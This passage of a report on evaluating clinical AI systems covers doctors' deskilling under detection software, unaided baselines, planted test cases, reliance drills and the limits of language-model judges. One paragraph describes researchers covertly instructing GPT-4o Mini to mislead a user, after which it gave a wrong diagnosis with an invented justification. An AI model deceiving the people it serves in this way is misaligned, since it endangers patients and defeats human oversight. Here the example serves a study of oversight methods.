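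How often judges correct the AI also depends on the type of finding. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits) but only 21% of those about benign masses. An evaluator who tested a panel only on macrocalcifications would overestimate its independence.

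Radiologists can have good reason to use AI even if it makes them worse judges of its output. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that AI support improved their detection of breast cancer, and that they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Reading a mammogram this way is sensible when the software is usually right, but it is a poor way to find the software's mistakes.

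Warning the panel about automation bias probably isn't enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* includes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's mistakes. According to RSNA, Dratsch's suggestions for everyday practice include showing the system's confidence and making users feel accountable for their decisions. A simpler option for an evaluation panel is to work without seeing the system's output.

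The patient's record may mention the warning or include a biopsy that a doctor ordered because of it. To hide the warning from the judges, someone outside the panel should remove such traces and give the judges only what was available before the system produced its output.

### Unaided detection in Poland

Most of the direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres in the ACCEPT trial. The centres introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021, and from then on it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

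The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly three months before the software's launch with those done in the three months afterwards on days when the software was not used. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the launch, when the doctors were still getting used to the software. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. All had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

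Before the software arrived, these doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53–0.89), where 1 means no change in the odds of finding an adenoma. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, so the decline in detection may have been mostly among less dangerous growths.

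On days with the software, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. The software seems to add about 3 percentage points compared with days without it. But detection with the software was also about 3 points lower than in the months before it arrived, though chance could explain that difference. If the fall in unaided detection is real, the 3-point gain may exist only because the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same effect may have inflated the benefit in earlier randomised trials. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) points out that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had already used such software.

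The study had no group of doctors who never got the software, so anything else that changed that winter could also have lowered detection. In one large change, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with the software, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues note that the later patients included more men and more people under sedation, which would normally raise detection. But the later patients were also younger, which would normally lower it, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of cases. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains, and notes that the study lacks withdrawal times, which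 would show whether the doctors had started to inspect the bowel more quickly.

The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since three unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary results.

Even if the software caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Each doctor did only about 39 assisted colonoscopies in the analysed period, which is few compared with a career of nearly three decades. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for reasons other than the software. They explain the fall by saying that people who get used to assistance become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. Attention might come back fairly quickly once the software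 is gone, but doctors would have to relearn a lost skill.

### Unaided detection in Norway

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), measured what happened after doctors stopped using the software. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

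Experienced doctors found at least one polyp that looked 5 mm or larger in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used the software, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. None of the changes was statistically significant. Three doctors found fewer polyps in the last phase than in the first, and three found more.

The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software. After its removal the rate was 36.3%, still above the starting level, but mostly because of who did the procedures. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, while two with high rates did more than half of the total. Adjusted for who did each procedure, the odds ratio between the first and last phases is 1.03 (0.79–1.34). Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to persist.

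This matters for judges who never learned to work alone. A young doctor's record with the software is weak evidence of how well that doctor would do without it. The seven Norwegians had some unaided experience, but a doctor who has used the software since the first day of training has none, and neither study included anyone like that. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) reports a related worry from interviews with 30 clinicians who look for melanoma: that beginners may gain most from AI guidance but are also the least able to recognise its errors, and that clinicians develop judgement by repeatedly making decisions themselves.

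### Comparing the two studies

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Records from before and after the software arrived | Planned trial with phases before, during and after use |
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, including 6 experienced |
| Unaided colonoscopies by experienced doctors | 795 before, 648 after | 1,075 before, 1,045 after |
| Assisted colonoscopies per doctor | About 39 in the analysed period | About 134 |
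| Timing of the later unaided work | While doctors still used the software on other days | After the software's removal |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma of any size, or a cancer | A polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's own estimate |
| Change among experienced doctors | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The intervals don't show that one study found deskilling and the other refuted it. They overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so an odds ratio of 0.8 fits both. That would mean a fall from 28% to about 24%, which most hospitals would want to know about. If the two odds ratios measured the same thing, a standard test of the difference between them would give *p* = 0.07, so chance could account for the difference.

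The Polish researchers made no sample-size calculation. The Norwegian researchers did, and they reported 87% power to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. The formula used earlier for hold-out groups gives about that figure when both experience groups are combined. For the experienced doctors alone, the power was nearer 70%, and for the others, comparing the first and last phases, it was a little over 40%. The trial would probably have detected a lasting fall among experienced doctors as large as the Polish one (about a 90% chance, treating each colonoscopy as independent), but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

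Both results could also be correct. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may last only as long as doctors keep using the software on other days. The studies also used different measures, so a doctor who stopped noticing 3 mm adenomas would do worse in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one. Alternatively, the Polish fall may have come largely from the change in patients.

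The Norwegian trial had no separate control group either, and its phases were spread over years. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors were on average almost two years past their first colonoscopy in the study, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same objection to a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after the software arrived and doctors with high detection rates improved faster. A commentary on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. It is only mildly reassuring, because doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years.

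Together, the Polish and Norwegian studies suggest that experienced doctors may do worse on unaided work while they are regularly using detection software, but there is no good evidence yet that the effect lasts after they stop. Neither study covers anything like ten years of use, or work outside colonoscopy. An evaluator therefore can't assume that long-term users are competent without the system, or that they aren't, and has to test the people who will serve as judges.

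### A baseline, and a judgement before the output

The best time to start testing judges is before launch, while they all still work without the system. Each judge should assess a set of cases with established answers, and the hospital should keep the results by person and by type of case. A service that didn't do this may have old records it can use instead. A radiologist who read mammograms in 2016 left written assessments, and cancer registries will by now have recorded most of the cancers she missed. She can reread a sample of the same images without the software. After ten years she is unlikely to remember them, though test conditions still differ from routine work.

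For the evaluation itself, judges should record an answer before anyone shows them the output, in a form they can't change afterwards. Some of the melanoma clinicians whom Partridge and colleagues interviewed already use AI in this order, as a check on a decision they have made. If the judges then see the output and answer again, the evaluator can tell the two kinds of dependence apart. Suppose two judges each see 20 cases in which the system is wrong:

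| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the output | 16 | 10 |
| Right after seeing the output | 10 | 10 |

Judges A and B finish with the same score. Judge A knew the right answer in 16 cases but switched to a wrong one in six of them after seeing the system's output, so A can serve on the panel as long as A doesn't see the output. Judge B wasn't influenced by the system but gets half of these cases wrong alone, so hiding the output won't make B more accurate.

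A test that records only the final answer would miss this. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counted a response as automation bias when it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. By that rule, any of B's errors that matched the system's would count as automation bias, even though B had made them before seeing the system's suggestion.

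Judges may try less hard on their first judgement if they know they will see the system's output afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. For cases that count towards the system's score, it is safer to tell the panel that they won't see the output, and then not to show it.

### Planted cases

The evaluator should also mix in cases that have known answers but look like all the others. Some must be cases that the system missed, because dependence affects the share *b* in the formula most. The answers must come from a source other than the system and its users. In cancer screening, some of the best candidates are interval cancers where both the software and the radiologist judged the image normal.

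If the panel finds planted misses about as often as planted cases that the system got right, its verdicts will give roughly the right sensitivity, even if the panel is far from perfect. If the two rates differ, the evaluator can sometimes correct the result. The panel in the earlier example confirmed all 80 of the system's finds but only 5 of its misses. If the planted cases show that this panel finds a quarter of such misses, those 5 imply about 20 in total, and the estimate goes back to 80%.

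The correction is imprecise when it rests on few planted cases. A panel that finds 5 out of 20 planted misses could have a true detection rate from about 11% to 47%, which puts the system's sensitivity between 64% and 88%. Several hundred planted cases would narrow the range enough to be useful, but few hospitals have that many well-documented misses, so they may have to share them.

Planted healthy cases are necessary too, because a judge who calls everything suspicious will find every planted cancer. Judges can also differ in how strict they are, so comparing scores between years requires a separate correction.

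### Days without the system, and reliance drills

Tests on stored cases don't cover skills that involve handling an instrument or talking to a client. For those, a service can switch the system off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did, and not announce the days in advance. This measures the group better than it measures individuals. Detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22% takes about 810 colonoscopies in each period. A doctor with a measured rate of 28% over 100 unaided colonoscopies could have a true rate between 20% and 38%, so nobody should lose a place on a panel because of one poor quarter. The service also needs to be sure that work without the system is acceptable care, as it still is in colonoscopy.

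In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose drills in which an organisation secretly introduces a mistake into the advice of a system in use and checks whether the user rejects it, much as companies send their staff fake scam emails. To show how easily this can be done, they gave GPT-4o Mini, a language model, a hidden instruction to mislead its user. When asked which heart disorder causes a particular sound, the model named the wrong one and invented a plausible reason. Without the instruction, it usually answered correctly.

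Hunter and colleagues' procedure has five steps. The organisation decides what kind of mistake to introduce, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for harm, and then helps people who relied on the system too much, starting with a simple warning. In their medical example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients, and the drill puts a small but important error in about one draft in a thousand. If a doctor tries to send one of these drafts, the email system blocks it and tells the doctor. Doctors can suspend the drills when something is urgent. For work where a false output is never safe, such as the command of nuclear weapons, they would allow drills only in a training environment.

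If one draft in a thousand contains a planted error, a doctor would have to handle about 20,000 emails to see 20 of them. That rate might keep people alert, but it produces too few errors to measure one person's reliability. An evaluator who needs individual results should plant errors at a higher rate in stored cases, though judges may become suspicious when errors are common.

Someone who fails a drill by accepting a planted mistake may have trusted the system too much, or may not have known the answer. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following the AI's advice on a problem that the user would have solved better alone. Telling the two explanations apart therefore requires the unaided baseline, which is another reason to collect it first.

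Drills may also do harm by making staff anxious about being tricked or leading them to reject good advice. Hunter and colleagues recommend debriefing people after each drill and watching for both problems. They also outline a trial to test whether drills reduce over-reliance, in which about 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills. They had not run the trial when they published the proposal, so drills are for now a reasonable idea without evidence that they work.

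Planted cases are harder to find outside medicine, because rejected applicants for loans or jobs have no reference standard. A bank can still use old applications from people who received loans. For recruiters, an evaluator can at least record their judgements before and after they see a system's ranking and measure how much the ranking changes those judgements. It is much harder to establish whether their first judgements were good, and an evaluator who appoints recruiters to a panel should say so.

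## Using machines as judges

A panel of tested experts is expensive. *EuroExec* (2026), a study in which human experts scored language models on business decisions, warns that an organisation loses access to its original experts over time and that a second group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Many evaluators now use a machine judge, a model that scores another system's output. It is usually a large language model, and researchers call the method "LLM-as-a-judge".

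### From instructions to verdict

The evaluator gives the model instructions, a scoring guide (rubric), the case and the output to score, and the model returns a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes this as *ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the output, *C* is everything else the evaluator supplies and *ŷ* is the verdict. This kind of judge has no other information about the case, so it can't examine the patient or phone the borrower.

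Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) used the method in *JHealthBench-L* to test how well language models answer patients' questions in Japan. They adapted 79 conversations from HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, and scored the answers against 1,022 criteria. Each criterion carries points, positive for something the answer should include and negative for a mistake. The judge receives the conversation, one answer and one criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". The case score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total. If an answer earns 9 points for telling someone to call an ambulance, loses 8 for a dangerous suggestion and misses a third criterion worth 5, it scores 1 out of 14, or 7%.

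A poor scoring guide can produce a misleading score even if the judge applies it correctly. One answer about chest pain told the user to call 119, the number for an ambulance in Japan. It scored 0.51 with a machine-translated guide that still required emergency numbers for Brazil, where the case came from, and penalised the answer for not suggesting aspirin. The same answer scored 0.84 with the guide that Japanese physicians had revised. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control were faults in the original guide, such as a criterion that took away 8 points for good first-aid advice.

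A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) points out that the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems (ten systems make 45 pairs), while scores for single answers are more likely to shift when the judge model changes. A service that follows one system for many years mostly needs such scores, so it has to be careful about changing the judge.

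### Why evaluators use them

The most obvious reason to use machines as judges is the volume of work. Scoring 18 models three times each on 1,022 criteria takes about 55,000 verdicts. At two minutes each, a physician would need over 1,800 hours. Machine judgements are also cheap. In 2023, *JudgeLM* reported a cost of about $4,000 for 100,000 judgements from GPT-4, or four cents each.

Machine judges are also fairly consistent. When Hisada and colleagues had their judge grade the same answers twice on unchanged criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed. Two physicians who graded answers separately disagreed on about 24% of the items, but that figure measures agreement between two people rather than one judge's consistency. A consistent judge can still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small models' scores were highly repeatable but correlated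 only weakly with human ratings.

The newest argument is that models now match or beat specialists on some of the tasks they would be judging. The Harvard-led study *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on 76 real emergency patients in Boston. The model and the physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three stages of each patient's visit. Two other physicians scored the lists, and for most lists they said they couldn't tell whether a person or a machine had written them.

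| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The figures are the share of cases where the list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages. Everyone worked from text alone. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey stressed that the task was a blinded second opinion, not a real-time decision. OpenAI has since replaced o1 with stronger models, so the result probably understates what current models can do on this task.

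Diagnosing patients and judging someone else's diagnoses are different tasks, and Brodeur and colleagues still used physicians for the judging. Hisada and colleagues tested several models both at answering patients and at judging answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave patients the best answers, scoring 0.627, while the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.488. As a judge, however, Qwen matched the physicians' verdicts slightly better than Claude did. An evaluator therefore has to test how well a model judges, even if it does the task itself well.

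### How often machines and physicians agree

HealthBench came with a large test of its machine judge, GPT-4.1. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, describe 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each item, and they disagreed on 22.5% of items. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Both kinds of agreement ranged from 55% to 75% on the benchmark's measure.

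GPT-4.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.709 overall. The F1 for a verdict such as "met" combines the share of true "met" items the judge found with the share of its "met" verdicts that were right. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", a judge that always returned "met" would be right that often, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

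More recent judges score higher. On a similar measure, Hisada and colleagues' nine judge configurations scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the physicians' final verdicts, while two physicians scored 0.756 against each other. This gap doesn't show that the machines were better, because they had the advantage of being compared with verdicts from a review that had settled the physicians' disagreements. If the review sided with one of the two physicians each time they disagreed, they matched the final verdict on about 88% of items on average, which is probably at least as good as the best machine.

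Training a judge for the task may help too. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared judges with two groups of physicians on 82,500 verdicts about Chinese medical answers. GPT-5.1 had an average macro F1 of 0.759, and a judge the researchers built reached 0.826.

Many other studies report Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments, two physicians gave the same rating to 87% of the tests that o1 suggested, but κ was only 0.26 because nearly all the ratings were favourable and the physicians would often have agreed by chance.

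A machine judge can also agree well with humans on average but poorly on a particular criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) combined the votes of three models to assess chatbots' replies to people showing signs of psychosis. Agreement with the human consensus was good overall (κ = 0.74), but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the criterion. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether chatbots gave in to simulated emergency patients. Three machine judges agreed almost perfectly with each of two clinicians on whether the chatbot gave in (κ = 0.957 and 0.936). But the clinicians also judged that the chatbot had avoided the issue in 5.3% and 10.5% of the 95 conversations, a label the machine panel never used. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a machine judge against physicians separately for each criterion,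 which seems right.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four machine judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians about whether an answer had expressed enough uncertainty. The comparison used only 50 items, but leniency is the more dangerous error when judging whether a system is safe. In *MedRealMM* (2026), machine judges agreed with physicians more closely about mistakes an answer should have avoided than about things it should have included. For GPT-5, agreement on a measure related to κ was 0.920 for mistakes to avoid and 0.768 for things to include.

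Disagreement among physicians limits how well any judge can do. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the case left out context or used ambiguous wording, but that genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving human and machine judges a fuller description of each case is therefore an easy improvement, though it would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

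### Shared mistakes

A judge is least useful when it tends to make the same mistakes as the system it judges. Suppose a system and a judge each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge passes any answer that matches its own. If their mistakes were unrelated, the judge would pass about 4 of the system's 20 wrong answers. If they were both wrong on 12 questions, it would pass 12.

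Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how common such correlated errors are. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

*k* = (*observed agreement* − *expected agreement*) / (1 − *expected agreement*)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. In the example, two unrelated models would agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the two models are both wrong on 12 of the 100 questions, they agree on 84%, so *k* is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each answer.

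The researchers then had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each model was and which mistakes it shared with others. Nine judge models marked the open-ended answers without access to the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models are similar in giving the same correct answers. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

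In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. A hospital that used Qwen2.5-72B's marks to choose between the two would have picked the less accurate model.

Using a judge from another developer may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. These models date from 2024 or earlier and the questions were multiple choice, so the trend may not hold for today's models or for open-ended advice. The study also shows only a correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and higher marks, so it can't prove that similarity causes them.

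Judges also have simpler biases, such as often favouring longer answers. When they compare two answers, their choice can depend on which comes first. An evaluator can remove this effect by having the judge score each answer separately. Mistakes that the judge and the system both make have no such easy fix.

As with a panel of experts, adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the psychosis study, the vote of three models agreed with humans no better than the best single model (0.74 versus 0.75). *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had language models repeat a comparison of AI tools that specialists had made. The models generally agreed with the specialists about the best tool but ranked the rest quite differently. The two closest judges had average correlations with the specialists of 0.467 and 0.267, and a group of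 models together had a correlation of −0.067, no better than a random order.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A jury of models came closer to the original expert panels' scores than a second set of human panels did, although the second set rescored only 30 cases. The number of judges is evidently a poor indicator of whether their verdict is right.

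### What a 90% pass rate can mean

Suppose a machine judge passes 900 of a system's 1,000 outputs, including 95% of the good ones. Calculating how many outputs are good also requires knowing how many bad ones the judge passed.

| Share of bad outputs the judge passes | Good outputs | Bad outputs | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 941 | 59 | 894 | 6 |
| 60% | 857 | 143 | 814 | 86 |
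| 85% | 500 | 500 | 475 | 425 |

The judge passes 900 outputs in every row. In the second row 86% of the outputs are good. In the third the judge shares the system's blind spots, and only 50% are. If *t* is the share of good outputs the judge passes and *f* is the share of bad ones, then

share of good outputs = (pass rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Evaluators can distinguish these situations only with cases that someone has labelled independently, not with the pass rate or a second machine judge that has the same blind spots. They also need to check where the labels came from, because a "ground truth" may be partly machine-made. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes this weakness in its own test of judges for computer code. People scored 15 of the 54 sets of files, and a model calibrated against their scores labelled the other 39.

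The formula is also more sensitive to mistakes in the judge's estimated error rates when the judge is poor. In the third row, if the judge actually passes 80% of bad outputs instead of 85%, the share of good outputs is 67%, not 50%. In the first row, a similar five-point error changes the answer by less than half a point. To estimate the 85% figure to within five points, the evaluator needs about 200 outputs that people have judged bad. The judge's error rates may also differ between types of case. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for this by including those rates in the estimate and letting them vary.

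A simpler correction uses a random sample of outputs that both people and the machine have judged. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) explain the method in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. The evaluator takes the machine's pass rate on all the outputs and adds the human pass rate in the sample minus the machine's pass rate in the sample. Suppose the machine passes 90% of all the outputs, including 180 of the 200 in the sample. If people pass 171 of the 200, the evaluator subtracts 4.5 percentage points and gets 85.5%. If they pass only 100, the evaluator subtracts 40 points and gets 50%.

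This corrects the bias without needing separate values for *t* and *f*, but it adds little precision. In both cases, the evaluator would get a slightly more precise answer by ignoring the machine and counting how many of the 200 outputs people had passed.

### When the system is better than its judge

Dorner and colleagues worked out what share of human labels a machine judge can replace if the evaluator combines its verdicts with the human ones optimally. Even with unlimited machine verdicts, that share is at most *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between the machine and human verdicts. For the three judges in the table, the limit is 44%, 17% and 3%.

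They then proved that *ρ*² can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system. Such a judge can therefore save at most half of the human labels. To see roughly why, suppose 50 of a system's 1,000 outputs are bad and the judge makes 50 mistakes. In a very favourable case, the judge rejects all 50 bad outputs and also 50 good ones. Half of its rejections are then wrong, and it saves about 47% of the labels. If it instead made its 50 mistakes by passing the bad outputs, it would pass every output and save no labels.

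Measuring a share of 86% to within three points takes about 520 human labels. The judge in the table's second row would lower that to about 435 at best, and a judge at the theoretical limit would lower it to 260. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with language models, the savings were mostly smaller than the limit allows.

Some exceptions to this limit matter for older decision-support systems. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the system, it can reduce the number of labels needed by up to three-quarters. A modern language model may well be that much better than a program from 2015. Judging can also be much easier than doing the task, as when the judge only has to check a dose against a printed maximum. The proof also assumes that the evaluator picks the cases to label purely at random. Sampling separately from different types of case might do somewhat better, although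 it rarely made much difference in Dorner and colleagues' tests.

A judge that is worse than the systems it compares can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. System A gets the same 80 right and 10 more, and system B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks an answer correct when it matches its own. System A matches it on the 80 questions and on the 10 where both are wrong, so it scores 90. System B matches it on the 80 and on the 5 where both are wrong, so it scores 85 and ranks below A, even though it got more questions right.

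Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens for yes-or-no questions when every system is right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't fit that condition exactly, but a milder version of the reversal has occurred with them. When Llama-3-70B, which was 79% accurate, supplied the answers for scoring ten leading models on a well-known set of exam questions, the models' ranking was badly scrambled.

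A machine judge that often agrees with experts can still be wrong about which of two systems is better. A judge that is right about 90% of outputs can score one system 10 points too high and another 10 points too low. Without more information, an evaluator could trust its ranking of two systems only if their scores differed by more than 20 points.

### People judging with a machine's help

An evaluator can also leave the verdict to a person and have the machine write a critique that lists possible faults in the output, each of which the person then checks. This should work best when a fault is easier to confirm than to find, as with a drug interaction that a reference book lists.

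Whether a machine-written critique helps a human judge depends on what the critique leaves out. Suppose a physician working alone spots 60 of 100 bad outputs. With a critique, she confirms 90% of the bad outputs it identifies but finds only 30% of the others, because the critique takes up her attention. She then catches more than 60 only if the critique identifies more than 50.

| Bad outputs the critique identifies | Confirmed by the physician | Others she finds herself | Total |
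|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | – | 60 | 60 |
| 70 of 100 | 63 | 9 | 72 |
| 30 of 100 | 27 | 21 | 48 |

With these figures, the critique has to catch more than half of the bad outputs to be worthwhile. A model that shares the system's blind spots might not catch that many. The loss of attention is plausible, since mammography readers in the eye-tracking study who used the software found far fewer of the cancers it missed than they did when reading without it.

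Even a good critique may help less than expected. In the trial mentioned earlier of doctors using a language model, Brodeur and colleagues report median scores of 92% for GPT-4 alone, 76% for doctors who could use it and 74% for doctors with only their usual resources. These doctors were making diagnoses rather than reviewing them, but people who review outputs may have the same difficulty telling good advice from bad.

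People and machines seem to work together better when writing scoring guides. In Hisada and colleagues' project, a model drafted criteria and cited Japanese sources, and specialists adopted its version for 81% of them and rewrote only 4%. Two other physicians then checked each case without knowing who had written what. They flagged problems in 5.0% of the adopted drafts and 6.7% of the specialists' own rewrites, so the specialists don't appear to have accepted the drafts carelessly. The model mostly added detail, while the physicians decided when to delete, split or reweight criteria. Foreign assumptions survived until that check in five criteria, where the draft already contained a Japanese term that made it look correct. The project had no group of physicians who wrote guides from scratch, so it isn't clear what the drafts led the specialists to overlook.

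*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared rankings of the same AI-written medical notes based on scoring guides written by clinicians and by language models. In the first four experiments, the median correlation was 0.47–0.57 between two clinicians' rankings and 0.34–0.44 between a clinician's and a model's. In the later experiments, agreement between clinicians and models (0.42–0.46) matched or exceeded agreement between clinicians (0.38–0.43). The models had improved a little, but the gap closed mostly because the clinicians agreed less with one another. According to the study, any two evaluators find it harder to agree when most of the notes are good. An evaluator who reports that a machine "agrees as well as physicians do" should also report how much the physicians agreed with one another.

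A service that wants to use critiques can test them on planted cases. The test should include faults that the critique misses, and reviewers should see the critique for only a random half of the cases. They should also give a verdict before reading it, for the same reason that expert judges should answer before seeing a system's output.

### Rules for use

The judge should come from a different model family than the system, because of the similarity effect that Goel and colleagues found. This can be hard to arrange because two products with different names may run on the same underlying model. The evaluator should ask both suppliers which model they use and write the answers into the contract. Even then, the important figure is how many of the system's bad outputs the judge passes, and the evaluator can measure this only with the human labels.

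The evaluator should also keep the judge's exact model version, instructions, scoring guide and settings unchanged. Companies regularly update and retire the models they offer online, so a model the hospital can store and run itself is safer. Hisada and colleagues chose Qwen3.8-27B as their main judge partly because other researchers could run it locally. If the judge has to change, both versions should score the same cases before the old one becomes unavailable.

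Every round needs a human-labelled sample, even if the judge is frozen, because the judge's error rates also depend on the system and can change when it is updated. The sample should be random, and the people who label it should have passed the tests for independent judges and shouldn't see the machine's verdicts. The evaluator should compare the two sets of verdicts criterion by criterion. That would quickly reveal a judge that never uses one of the labels, as in the study of emergency patients.

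Where real outcomes exist, they should take priority over any judge's opinion, provided the evaluator has accounted for the system's influence on them. A biopsy result or a repaid loan doesn't depend on what a language model learned from its training data. Machine judges are more useful for qualities that no outcome records, such as whether a letter explains a diagnosis clearly. If a judge rates 95% of a triage system's advice as safe, but more of the patients sent home are coming back within a week, the hospital should investigate those patients' cases first.

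## Keeping scores comparable and deciding when to evaluate again

If a hospital evaluates its system again and the score drops from 82 to 76, the system may have got worse, but the judges may also have become stricter or the cases harder. The hospital needs to know which before it acts. It also has to decide how long it can rely on one score before evaluating again.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studies both problems in a system that interviews job applicants by video. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart, on nine criteria such as delays, interruptions and the structure of the conversation. The system conducts interviews instead of advising a recruiter, so it isn't a decision-support system, but scoring a decision-support system's advice over several years poses the same measurement problem.

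The study is a preliminary working paper, and only three reviewers did the scoring, one of them in a single batch. The system belongs to micro1, a recruitment firm whose event announcement, *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026), lists Esposito as its chief economist. Zhang, who is at Harvard, has also written with Esposito and the firm's chief executive. That earlier paper, *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), argues that AI will keep needing human evaluation however good it gets. Since micro1 recruits people for this kind of work, it would benefit if readers concluded that evaluations go out of date quickly.

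### What a new reviewer does to the average

Zhang and Esposito treat each score as the sum of three parts:

*y* = *θ* + *γ* + *ε*

Here *y* is the score, *θ* is the system's true state at the time, and *γ* is the reviewer's severity, which is negative for a strict reviewer. The noise, *ε*, covers anything specific to one interview, such as an applicant's bad connection. Averaging over many interviews shrinks the noise but not the severity, because a strict reviewer is strict every time. The average score for a batch is *θ* plus the average of the reviewers' *γ* values, weighted by each reviewer's share of the cases, plus a little noise.

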